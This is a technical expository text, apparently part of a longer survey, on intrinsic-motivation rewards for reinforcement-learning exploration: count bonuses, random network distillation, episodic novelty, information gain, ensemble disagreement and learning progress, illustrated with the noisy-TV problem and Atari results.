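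Le and colleagues removed the task reward and put agents in a single 3-D room with three objects to pick up. The RND agent did worse than one acting at random, even though no noise had been added. They blame the agent's limited view, which leaves it without enough information to make good predictions. This explanation is less convincing for RND than for a method that predicts the next frame, because RND's network only has to process the current observation.

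The clearest natural example is Bank Heist, an unmodified Atari game in which the player drives through mazes and robs banks. The banks appear in new places each time the car enters another maze. In gameplay videos from earlier curiosity research, Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed an agent that kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite. The agent could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. When they trained such an agent, using inverse-dynamics features and no reward except surprise, it explored at first and then fell into the same loop. Most of the other methods they tried avoided the loop but did not explore especially well either.

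Atari games are mostly deterministic, so the banks' new positions probably depend on something in the game's memory that the screen does not show. If so, a model with access to that memory could predict them, and the trap comes from hidden information rather than true randomness, though the agent behaves the same way in either case. Such a loop is easy to miss in a study of dozens of games, because a low score could just mean that the agent explores badly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found this one by watching the agent play.

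## Rewarding novelty

A surprise reward is high when the agent's predictions fail, and its predictions about the television never stop failing. A novelty reward is higher the less often the agent has encountered what it sees. Either reward can be high when the other is low. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, but neither heads nor tails is new after a few tosses. A hotel guest who has walked along nine identical floors can predict what the tenth looks like, but has never been there.

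### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward is the count bonus:

r = β / √N(x)

N(x) is the number of times the agent has seen observation x, including this time, and β scales the bonus. The bonus is β the first time the agent sees x, β/2 the fourth time and β/10 the hundredth.

The bonus uses a square root because the typical error in an average of N noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore falls at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about what x leads to. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that, in a world small enough to list every state, this gives a theoretical guarantee limiting how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. A bonus that falls as 1/N fades too early to provide this guarantee.

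Suppose the agent has pressed one device's button 25,600 times:

| Device | Surprise at the next press | Count bonus by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 bits | β/160 |
| Television | 8 bits | about β/10 |
| Puzzle box, if it always makes the same movement | 0 bits | β/160 |
| Cipher | 8 bits, or 0 for an agent that has broken it | about β/10 |
| Book, if every page counts as new | 8 bits | β |

The count bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has seen an observation. The agent has seen the lit lamp 25,600 times and each of the television's 256 pictures about 100 times, so the bonus for the television is about sixteen times the bonus for the lamp (√25,600 = 160 and √100 = 10). Breaking the cipher doesn't change the bonus, because predicting a picture doesn't change how many times the agent has seen it.

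The television keeps its advantage over the lamp even as its bonus fades. If the room held only those two devices, an agent that always pressed the button with the larger bonus would press the television about 256 times for every press of the lamp.

Fading does help when the task has its own reward. In the earlier example of a goal 100 steps away, the television was worth more than the goal as long as each press added more than 0.0037. With β = 0.05, the television's bonus drops below that after about 47,000 presses, and the goal becomes the better choice. But if the television never repeats a picture, every press earns the full β forever.

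### Counts where nothing repeats

Exact counts are a poor measure of novelty for images. Almost every frame from a camera or a video game differs from every earlier frame in at least one pixel, so almost every frame has a count of one.

Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which they derive from a density model. This is a model that assigns each frame a probability according to the frames the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of frame x before the model trains on it, and ρ′ its probability immediately afterwards. If the model were counting, these would be

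ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

where N̂ is the pseudo-count of x and n̂ is the total for all frames. Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Training on a familiar frame hardly changes its probability. If training once on a frame x raises its probability from 10% to 14.3%, the pseudo-count is about 2, whereas if the probability rises only to 10.45%, the pseudo-count is about 20.

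Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different places each time the chicken reaches the top of the screen, so an exact count would treat each crossing as new. The pseudo-count for crossings started near zero and grew roughly in line with the true number. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the agent had visited about 140,000 times, compared with 1,285 visits to the top.

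*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the method needs a density model whose learning slows down over time. If the model always moved its probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest observation, the formula would never give the lamp a pseudo-count above 99, so the agent would keep receiving a bonus of about β/10 for the lamp forever.

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, use a simpler method. They turn each frame into a short code and count the codes:

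r = β / √n(φ(x))

One way to get the code φ(x) is to multiply the frame by a fixed random matrix with k rows and keep only the sign of each result. This gives k bits, and similar frames tend to share a code. The value of k sets how finely the agent distinguishes frames. With k = 8 there are only 256 codes, so even static that never repeats would soon stop earning a reward, but a new room might share its code with an old one. With k = 64 there are about 18 billion billion codes, and almost every screen of static would get a new one.

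### Copying a random network

A second paper of 2018 by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measures novelty without counting anything. RND, the method it introduces, uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ trains on the frames the agent meets and learns to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the predictor's error:

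r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output has no inherent meaning, but the predictor can learn it only from examples, so its error is large on frames unlike those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this by training predictors on a fixed number of images of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with varying numbers of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of the other digit had smaller errors on unseen examples of it.

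Prediction error indicates novelty only when it is caused by too little training data. Random network distillation (RND) avoids error caused by randomness because the same frame always produces the same target output. It also avoids error caused by a limited model, since the designers can choose a target that the predictor can copy.

The television therefore stops attracting the agent. After 25,600 presses, the predictor has trained on each of the 256 pictures about 100 times and can learn the right output for all of them, although the agent still cannot predict which picture comes next. Static can still trap an RND agent, as it did in the maze of Le and colleagues, because a fixed target removes randomness from the outputs the predictor must learn but does not stop static from producing new images.

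The reward also tracks novelty imperfectly. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that bonuses differ between states at the start of training, when all states should be equally new, and that inconsistent bonuses after long training hinder deep exploration. It proposes training the predictor on a random distribution of targets. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) similarly samples the target's output from a normal distribution.

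### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

Progress on novelty rewards was for some years largely a matter of scores on Montezuma's Revenge:

| Method | Training frames | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing (2016), best of three choices of features | 200 million | 238 |
| Pseudo-counts (2016), best run | 100 million | 6,600 |
| PPO with no curiosity reward (2018) | about 2 billion | 2,497 |
| PPO with a surprise reward (2018) | about 2 billion | 400 |
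| PPO with RND (2018) | about 2 billion | 8,152 |
| Average human player | – | 4,753 |

The rows are only loosely comparable, because the amount of training varies and the pseudo-count score comes from a single good run. The pseudo-count agent reliably visited 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. The last three agents make a fairer comparison because they come from the same experiments. RND beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and in one run it visited all 24 rooms, completed the level and scored 17,500.

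RND did less well in other games. In Pitfall! neither RND nor plain PPO found any positive reward. In Private Eye, RND scored 8,666, compared with 105 for PPO and a human average of 69,571.

The surprise agent in this comparison predicted random features of the next frame and was otherwise set up the same way as RND. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experiment used sticky actions, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it through. Sticky actions are equally common everywhere, but at a doorway they determine what the whole screen will show. Randomness that is equally common everywhere can therefore still create a noisy TV if its effects are larger in some places than in others.

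The strongest evidence for seeking novelty without any objective comes from agents that never received the game's score. With RND as its only reward, one agent found 21 rooms. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a top score of 6,700, though not consistently. To reach new rooms, the agent has to pick up keys and open doors, and the game gives points for both. Once an interaction becomes repetitive, the agent has no reason to repeat it, so it does not always score those points.

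Burda and colleagues also found that exploration improved when the agent's intrinsic return continued past the end of a game. If it stopped there, dying would cut off all future novelty rewards and make the agent too cautious about difficult jumps. They did not extend the game's own rewards past the end, because the agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die deliberately and repeat.

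### Dancing with skulls

After an RND agent had learned to collect all the points it reliably could, it often kept playing near things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that dangerous situations stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and sustain. An agent can stand in an empty corridor for a thousand frames, but most attempts to stay beside a skull end quickly. This explanation is tentative, and the behaviour might fade with enough practice, because an agent that had learned to survive beside the skull would produce plenty of training examples. Until then, the reward is high partly because the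 situation is deadly. In a game the agent only loses a life, but a robot with the same reward could have an incentive to balance at the top of a staircase.

Some of this dancing might be useful practice at jumping over skulls. But it looks degenerate because the agent had already collected the points within its reach, and the dancing didn't lead it to any new rooms.

RND also failed at exploration that required planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last two doors block the way to the room that completes the level, so the agent has to save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and the curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to compensate, so the agent rarely found the right strategy.

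Fading rewards can also make an agent abandon a promising route. Suppose two long corridors lead off a hall, and the agent explores half of the first before wandering into the second. Exploring that half used up most of the bonus there, so when the agent finishes the second corridor, little reward remains along the way to lead it back to the unexplored half of the first.

### Memory within an episode

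Episodic novelty is one way to restore that reward. It compares each observation only with what the agent has seen since the current attempt, or episode, began, so both corridors count as new again when the next episode starts.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, define an observation as novel if the agent would need more than k steps to reach it from anything in memory. A neural network estimates this. It trains on pairs of observations from the agent's own history, and learns to tell pairs at most k steps apart from pairs much further apart. The bonus is

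r = α(c − s)

where s is close to 1 if the new observation seems reachable from memory and close to 0 if it does not. The constant α sets the scale. Observations with a large enough bonus go into the memory, which the agent empties at the end of the episode.

The constant c determines whether familiar places give zero or negative reward. With c = 0.5, an agent that walks in circles loses reward, which encourages it to go elsewhere. But an agent that can end the episode early might do so to avoid the penalty. Savinov and colleagues found that c = 0.5 worked well for episodes of fixed length and preferred c = 1 when the length could vary.

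In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Savinov and Lillicrap explain why this definition of novelty should protect an agent from a television with a limited number of channels. After a while, the agent has all the shows in memory, whatever order they appear in. The definition should also work for an unlimited number of channels, because each picture is only one button press away from the last, but the network has to recognize a picture it has never seen as another television picture.

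"Episodic Curiosity through Reachability" compared an agent using episodic curiosity with one using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which rewards surprise. Both agents carried a laser-like gadget through 3-D mazes. The surprise agent kept firing at the walls because it could not predict the marks. The marks were not random, but predicting them seems to have required more physics than the agent could learn. The episodic agent explored the maze instead. It reached the goal at least twice as often in levels with very sparse rewards, and covered at least four times as much ground when there was no task reward. In a separate test, a simulated ant learned to walk with the episodic curiosity reward alone.

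Reachability suits mazes better than the room of five devices, where everything is one press away from everything else. An agent with this reward would soon stop getting reward from the television, but it would have no more reason to press the puzzle box. This is because the reward uses the effort needed to reach something as a sign that it is worth seeing, and the puzzle box takes no effort to reach.

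*Never Give Up* (2020) measures episodic novelty by distance instead. It converts each frame into a list of numbers, finds the k most similar frames in the episode's memory, and gives each a similarity of

K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

Here d is the distance between the two frames, d_m² is a running average of the squared distances to such neighbours, and ε is a small constant. An identical frame has a similarity of 1, while a frame at the typical distance has a similarity of about 0.001 when ε = 0.001. The sum of these similarities works like a count that includes near-matches. The method combines this episodic signal with a lifelong one, so places the agent has visited over many episodes give a smaller reward.

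Later tests of episodic methods have had mixed results. Hou and colleagues tested several methods on two kinds of transition between handwritten digits. A zero always led to the same zero, while a one led to a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. A recent episodic method that measures novelty by temporal distance kept giving the random transitions more reward than the fixed ones. They also had to rebuild Never Give Up from its description, and their version earned no points on Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million steps. That failure may be partly due to how they rebuilt it.

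Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, gave all their agents the same underlying system and changed only the intrinsic reward. In three grid-world tasks with action-triggered noise, successes fell to almost none for RND, for the purely episodic method E3B, and for APT, which rewards the agent for spreading its visits across many different states. But on a puzzle with nine buttons, noise had little effect on RND. The comparison disadvantages episodic methods because these agents planned over imagined sequences of only about 15 steps, which leaves little history to compare with.

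Even without noise, the variety of states an agent visited was a poor predictor of its success. APT and E3B visited the most varied states across the grid-world tasks, but only APT gained a clear advantage from this, and only on one task. On the nine-button puzzle, APT pressed buttons roughly ten times as often as the researchers' own method to reach similar coverage.

### What counts as the same

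Every novelty reward depends on a decision about which observations count as the same. Suppose a game displays a running clock. If the agent counts whole frames, it gets a new observation and a reward of β every second it stands still. If it ignores the clock, it soon gets no reward for standing still, but it may also overlook a door that opens only at noon.

This decision can greatly change the agent's bonus for reading the book of random symbols. If the agent counts each page separately, it receives β per page until the book runs out. If it counts only the symbols, the bonus falls to about β/10 after 25,600 pages, the same as for the television. The television's bonus also depends on what the agent counts. If the agent counted button presses and ignored the pictures, the bonus would fall to β/160, the same as for the lamp.

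Tang and colleagues tested the effect of features directly. They used the same counting rule with three ways of describing the screen: raw pixels, a code learned by an autoencoder, and a preset simplification called BASS. These are the average scores after 50 million steps:

| Features | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Solaris | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No count bonus | 0 | 121 | 2,758 | 2,869 |
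| Pixels | 0 | 263 | 2,897 | 4,683 |
| Autoencoder | 75 | 445 | 4,467 | 5,214 |
| BASS | 238 | 616 | 1,201 | 3,150 |

BASS did best on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, but on Solaris it did worse than no bonus. No description of the screen was best for every game. Tang and colleagues conclude that a good code must have the right level of detail and capture information relevant to the task. The second requirement is a problem for an agent that has not yet learned which information is relevant.

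In pseudo-counts and RND, a density model or neural network determines which states count as similar, so the criterion is harder to inspect. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on their choice of density model and that they did not address where this generalization comes from. If the features are learned during exploration, the code can change as the agent learns, and old counts can then refer to the wrong states. Tang and colleagues therefore had to keep their learned codes fairly stable.

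A designer could make the count bonus work in the room of five devices by treating all the television's pictures as one observation and each new movement of the puzzle box as a separate one. The designer would have to know in advance that the agent can learn something from the movements but not from the pictures. Designers of novelty bonuses for text must similarly choose which answers to count as the same, since two answers can express the same idea in different words.

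## Rewarding information gain

A count bonus leads the agent to the puzzle box only if a designer has decided in advance which observations to treat as different. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If the agent already knows how likely each picture on the television is, seeing the next one changes none of those beliefs, even if it is surprising and new.

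### A change of belief, in bits

Let w be a hypothesis about how the world works, such as "the puzzle box follows rule 7". The agent gives each hypothesis a probability p(w), and after an observation o′ it uses Bayes' rule to update this to p(w | o′). The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones:

gain(o′) = Σ_w p(w | o′) log [p(w | o′) / p(w)]

If 16 rules were equally likely and one press leaves only rule 7 possible, the gain is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The gain is never negative. Evidence against a confident belief can leave the agent less certain than before, but the agent still gets a reward because its beliefs have changed.

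The agent has to choose an action before it knows what it will observe, so it needs the average gain over all the possible observations:

E[gain] = Σ_o′ p(o′) Σ_w p(w | o′) log [p(w | o′) / p(w)]

By Bayes' rule, p(w | o′) / p(w) equals p(o′ | w) / p(o′). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

E[gain] = H(o′) − E_w[H(o′ | w)]

where H is entropy. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the observation. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true, which is the noise. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, build their agent on this formula and trace the idea to Lindley's work of 1956 on choosing experiments.

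For the five devices, the formula gives:

| Device | Total uncertainty at first press | Noise | Expected gain at first press | Expected gain later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Television | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Puzzle box | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Cipher, for an agent that can search the seeds | 8 bits | 0 bits | 8 bits | About 8 more bits over the next few presses, then 0 |
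| Book | 8 bits | 0 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits on each new page |

The television's zero depends on the agent knowing the odds. If it did not know how often each picture appears, it would have 255 unknown frequencies to learn (the last one follows, because they add up to 1). After n presses, the typical error in each estimate has shrunk in proportion to 1/√n. Narrowing a belief by a factor of √n takes ½ ln n nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The total for all the frequencies is therefore about (255/2) ln n plus a constant, and the n-th press adds about

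255 / (2n) nats

once n is well above 256. At press 10,000 this is 0.013 nats, or 0.018 bits, compared with the 8 bits of surprise that the same press still produces. The reward never quite reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to compete with anything the agent can learn quickly.

An agent that cannot search the cipher's seeds cannot calculate its true information gain. If the agent's model treats the pictures as random draws with known odds, the agent calculates a gain of 0 and ignores the cipher. This keeps it from getting stuck there, but it also gives up on a cipher that a better search would solve.

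### Worthless facts

An agent that maximized information gain would ignore the television and read the book. If γ = 0.99 and the book never ends, reading gives a discounted return of 800 bits, as much as the television gave under a surprise reward. Pressing the puzzle box before reading gives 796 bits. If the book did end, the agent would still finish it before touching the box.

Rewarding information gain makes an agent less prone to seek noise, but it still rewards learning worthless facts. The formula treats a page and the puzzle box much the same way, because each hides a fixed answer that one look reveals, and looking again shows nothing different. The page gives twice the reward only because it has 256 possible symbols while the box has 16 possible rules. The formula measures how much the agent's beliefs change, not how many later questions the new belief would answer.

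Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, say that a curious agent should acquire "necessary truths about how the world works in general", as opposed to contingent facts about how the world happens to be. They equate the necessary truths with epistemic knowledge and the contingent facts with noise. The book doesn't fit this division, because its symbols are contingent facts that the agent can learn permanently. The mathematical distinction is between what more data would settle and what it would not, and many accidental details can be learned from data, such as the position of every pebble on a beach.

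One answer is that an agent without a task can't know which facts will be useful. The book's symbols might open a safe, which is a reason to read some of the book, but not all of it before pressing the box once. In any world with more detail than the agent has time to record, most of the available information is probably about trivial things like pebbles.

A designer could instead narrow the hypotheses. If w covers the puzzle box's rule but not the contents of the pages, a new page has 8 bits of uncertainty whether or not w is known, so the expected gain from reading it is 8 − 8 = 0 bits. But the designer has to decide beforehand which facts matter, as with a count bonus. An agent with these hypotheses would also never read the book to find the safe's combination.

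Researchers can at least check afterwards whether the information an agent gathered was useful. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes DySCOVER, a robotic system that uses a curiosity signal to collect images for training a vision model. The researchers judge the system mainly by how well that model reconstructs images not used in training. A robot that had collected mostly images of pebbles should do badly on this test, unless the test images also showed pebbles.

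### VIME and a belief about every weight

For a neural network, w is the full set of weights, and Bayes' rule requires a sum over every possible setting of them. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, replace the exact calculation with an approximation:

1. The world model is a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has a single number for each weight, while this one has a bell curve with a mean μ and a width σ, so it represents a whole range of hypotheses.
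2. After each action, the method works out how the curves would shift if the network trained on that one transition. It takes a single optimization step to estimate this.
3. The divergence between the shifted curves and the old ones stands in for the information gain. A weight whose mean moves to μ′ while its width stays the same contributes (μ′ − μ)² / 2σ² nats.
4. The method divides the total by a typical value from recent attempts, multiplies it by a constant η, and adds it to the task reward.
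5. At intervals, the network itself trains on a store of past transitions.

If a weight moves by 0.1, it contributes 0.005 nats when the width σ is 1 and 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1. The agent therefore gets more reward for an observation that shifts something it was confident about.

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated machines that got a reward only for succeeding: a car escaping a valley, a cart swinging a pole upright, and a two-legged "cheetah" running forward five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never succeeded, and agents rewarded for prediction error did not do well either. VIME reached the goal in most cases. It also produced coordinated swimming in a two-link robot that had to learn to move before it could collect any reward. When η was too high, the agent prioritized exploring over the task.

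None of these tests included a noisy TV, and the observations were short lists of at most 33 numbers. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) say in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* that such methods are difficult to scale to images. The fourth step also weakens the method's theoretical protection. Suppose an agent has spent all its recent time at a television with unknown frequencies. Each press changes the agent's beliefs very little, but the method divides that small change by other small changes, so a typical press could still give a reward of about η.

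Houthooft and colleagues also link information gain to improvements in compression, a form of learning progress. The formula for compression improvement is the one for information gain with the old and new beliefs swapped, and they found no significant difference between the two formulas in their experiments.

### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta use a small committee in place of a bell curve for every weight. They train five world models on the same task, starting each from different random weights and giving each its own random sample of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

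r = average over models of ‖f_k(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here f_k is the prediction of model k and f̄ is the average prediction. The models have little data from a new place, so their predictions there differ. After enough visits the predictions converge, and the reward fades.

The models' predictions should also converge when outcomes are noisy, because a model that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average outcome. In the earlier example, a 1,000-pixel screen turns all black or all white on a coin toss. Every model eventually predicts mid-grey, so a surprise reward stays at 250 per toss, while the variance between models falls towards zero. If each model averaged its own sample of n tosses, the variance would be about 250/n, which shrinks at the same rate as the information gain from the television with unknown frequencies.

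Models can also agree when none of them can predict the outcome. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys don't move randomly, but no realistic model will predict where each one ends up. An agent rewarded for surprise could play with them indefinitely, whereas an agent rewarded for disagreement among five models would get no reward once all five predicted the same average outcome. The second agent would abandon the cipher for the same reason.

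One test used handwritten digits, where a zero always led to another zero and a one led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both kinds of transition, while the surprise reward stayed higher for the random ones. In a maze with a television and remote control, the disagreement agent did better than a surprise agent. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

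They also tested the method on a real robot arm. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements and 1% for an arm trained on surprise. Some of the gap between the two trained arms probably comes from the training method rather than the reward. Disagreement depends only on the models' predictions and not on what happens next, so the researchers could use calculus to adjust the policy directly, while the surprise agent had to learn by trial and error.

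Sekar and colleagues' Plan2Explore agent learns a world model that compresses images into a short internal description, then uses the model to simulate sequences of actions. The exploration policy trains on these simulated sequences to find places where five small models' predictions of the next step differ. The agent can therefore head for a place it expects to be informative, whereas earlier methods mostly rewarded it after it had arrived and the novelty had started to wear off.

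After exploring without any task, the agent received a reward function and learned to maximize it using imagined experience, with no further practice in the environment. Across 20 simulated control tasks, it did better than earlier curiosity methods and came close to an agent that had received the task reward throughout.

To link disagreement to information gain, Sekar and colleagues assume that every outcome is normally distributed with the same fixed variance. The noise term in the formula is then constant, so the agent can maximize information gain by maximizing total uncertainty, which they measure by the variance between the models' predictions. They note that when the noise varies from place to place, the method measures what the agent learns about the average outcome.

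But the same disagreement can correspond to very different information gains. If the agent's uncertainty about an average has variance V and the noise has variance σ², both normally distributed, one observation gives an expected gain of ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits. With V = 1, an accurate instrument with σ = 0.1 gives 3.3 bits and a poor one with σ = 10 gives 0.007 bits. An agent rewarded for disagreement would get the same reward from both, at least until it had used the poor instrument often enough to learn the average.

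### Subtracting the noise

Aleatoric Mapping Agents, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced, do without a committee. One network makes two predictions for each pixel, its average value and its variance, and the reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

r = ‖x′ − μ̂‖² − η·(sum of the predicted variances)

On the coin-toss screen, the network learns to predict 0.5 for each pixel with a variance of 0.25. The error and the sum of the predicted variances are both 250, so the reward is zero when η = 1.

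The network learns the variance from its own errors. For a single pixel with average squared error e and predicted variance v, training minimizes

e/v + λ log v

A larger v reduces the first part and increases the second. The minimum is at v = e/λ, so with λ = 1 the network learns to predict a variance equal to its typical error. With a smaller λ, it attributes more of the error to noise.

In grid worlds, the agent's exploration depended on λ. With λ = 0.1, it found 100 new states without a noisy TV and 92 with one. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the TV and 5 with it. By the formula above, λ = 0.1 should make the network overestimate the noise up to tenfold, and the researchers had to stop the reward from going below zero. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the method was less sensitive to its settings. It did better than RND, inverse-dynamics curiosity and ensemble disagreement when the game included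 a noisy TV, but RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity did better without one.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues split prediction error into three parts and aimed to subtract only the noise term. But e includes every error the network keeps making, so the network will also learn to discount the cipher's error, which is all bias.

The method could also fail to reward real discoveries. In a corridor of puzzle boxes, each with its own rule, the network may learn after a few hundred boxes that the first press on a new box is always unpredictable. It would then predict a high variance for the next box, and subtracting that variance would leave no reward for trying it, although one press would reveal the box's rule. The pages of the book would also earn no reward, which is the result we want there. The method can't distinguish the two cases because in both, the error on a first look is about the size the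 network predicted.

Curiosity in Hindsight separates noise from ignorance after the agent has seen the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues explain it with a bet on a hidden die. You bet on six and lose. You couldn't have predicted the loss, but if you know the rules, you can deduce that the die landed on a number from one to five, and knowing that, you would have expected to lose. If you didn't know the rules, you couldn't deduce this, and you might learn something from more bets.

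Their agent uses two networks. The first takes the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a hindsight code, which represents the hidden die. The second takes the situation, the action and this code, and reconstructs the outcome. The agent's reward is mostly the reconstruction error. For the television, the code can contain the randomly drawn picture, so the error goes to zero.

The first network could make all errors zero by copying every outcome into the code, so a second term in the objective penalizes codes that depend on the situation or the action. The random choice of a television picture can go into the code because it depends on neither, but the world model has to learn the consequences of walking through a particular door. Jarrett and colleagues added this method to an existing agent, BYOL-Explore, and report the best exploration of Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions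 at the time, with no loss in performance when the actions were not sticky.

### Conditional Information Gain

All of these rewards treat each step separately, so an imagined plan can collect the same piece of information several times. If one corridor is uncertain, a plan that walks up and down it gets the full disagreement reward on every pass, because the models don't train until the agent has actually gone there. Joseph and colleagues address this with Conditional Information Gain, which gives step t of a plan the reward

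r_t = log(D_t + σ²d − R_t)

D_t is the disagreement between five models, as in Plan2Explore. The term σ²d uses the models' remaining errors to estimate the total noise, where d is the number of values they predict. It makes disagreements much smaller than the noise count for little. R_t is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the plan already account for. The method calculates it from how closely the pattern of disagreement at step t matches the patterns before it.

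Suppose D_t is 4 and σ²d is 1. The first step into the corridor gives log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Repeating it exactly gives R_t = 4²/(4 + 1) = 3.2, so the reward falls to log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits. A step that raises an unrelated question still gets 2.3 bits. This correction makes plans less repetitive, but it doesn't protect against the book, because every page raises a new question.

Joseph and colleagues compared the method with six others on twelve tasks, running each one five times. Six tasks were grid worlds, six involved a simulated robot, and five of the twelve included noise that the agent could trigger. The agents received no task reward. On the three noisy grid worlds, Plan2Explore and the new method kept succeeding, while RND and the other methods without an ensemble almost never did. Having an ensemble was not sufficient, though, since the success rate also collapsed for a method that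 multiplied disagreement by an episodic novelty bonus.

The new method had the best overall score, and in one clean grid world it succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. However, APT, which rewards varied states, succeeded about twice as often as the new method in a clean maze with locked doors, hidden keys and balls blocking the way. Plan2Explore and RND finished exploring first in a small scene with a drawer, a window and two buttons. The researchers also tested the method without parts of its formula in a task with a four-legged robot. The agent explored more slowly without R_t, but they could not detect a separate benefit from the noise term.

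### Why ensembles sometimes fail on noise

Joseph and colleagues describe ensemble methods as "immune to the distractor by construction", whereas Mavor-Parker and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that ensembles cannot reliably resist random observations. Their results conflict less than these statements suggest. In the 2022 paper's grid worlds, the ensemble also explored well despite the noise, but it did badly in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, where the noisy TV replaced the whole frame.

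According to the argument for ensembles, the models agree only after enough data, and the amount they need depends on how well they generalize from one observation to the next. In the noisy grid worlds of 2026, the agent's action changed only the colours of the floor or of a single orb, the layout stayed visible, and the models worked on a compressed description of the image. In the 2022 games, each full screen of random pixels was an input on which none of the models had trained, so they could keep making different predictions about what would follow it. In the formula 250/n for the coin-toss screen, n counts experiences that the models treat as the same kind of event, so it barely grows if they treat every screen of static as a new one.

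The claim of immunity "by construction" is therefore too strong, as one of the 2026 results also suggests. When the four-legged robot could change the colours of its maze's walls, Plan2Explore covered less of the maze than it did without this noise, while Conditional Information Gain covered almost as much as before.

Ensembles can also give too little reward. Jarrett and colleagues warn that the models often converge on the same outputs too early, especially when the networks are large. The agent then gets no reward for visiting places it doesn't yet understand, just as if it had already learned about them.

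## Rewarding learning progress

To reward information gain, an agent has to keep track of its own beliefs, for instance through a committee of models. Learning progress is the fall in prediction error over time, so it needs only the errors of one model:

r = e_before − e_after

Here e_before is the model's error before it trains on some new experience, and e_after is its error on the same experience afterwards. The agent gets no reward if the error does not change, whether it is large or small. It should therefore stop seeking out both what it cannot learn and what it has already learned.

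The formula does not specify which material to measure the error on. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, compare two choices. One measures the error on the observation the agent has just made, and the other adds up the errors on everything it sees later. If the error is surprise in bits, the five devices pay as follows:

| Device | Error measured on the observation just made | Error measured on later observations |
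|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Television, with known odds | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Puzzle box | 4 bits at the first press, then 0 | 4 bits for the first press if the agent presses again, then 0 |
| Cipher, until the agent breaks it | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Book | 8 bits on each new page | 8 bits for a page the agent rereads, 0 for any other |

The first measure rewards every new page of the book, as information gain did. The second rewards a page only when the agent returns to it, because the pages are unrelated. An agent that could turn back would therefore read every page twice, earning 8 bits for two presses, compared with 4 from the puzzle box.

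The agent would earn no reward from the book if it compared its errors on successive new pages, because those errors stay at 8 bits. But it would have to decide which observations are new pages and which are repeats, and novelty rewards depend on the same decision.

The cipher poses a different problem. Suppose an agent has tried 60,000 of the 65,536 seeds without success. Its uncertainty about the seed has fallen from 16 bits to about 12.4, but it still predicts the next picture as badly as at the start, so it has received no reward. All the reward comes when it finds the seed. An agent guided by its recent progress may give up before then, because until it finds the seed, the cipher gives it no more reward than the television does.

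### From error to improvement

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress in 1991, in the same paper where he criticized rewarding prediction error. His system adds a confidence module, which learns to predict how wrong the world model will be. After each step, the world model and the confidence module both train, and the controller's reward is the drop in the predicted error. Schmidhuber also wanted the agent to try easy things before hard ones, which a reward for error doesn't encourage.

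In the experiment, an agent moved around a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The world model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search. The comparison did not include an agent rewarded for error, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement rather than error.

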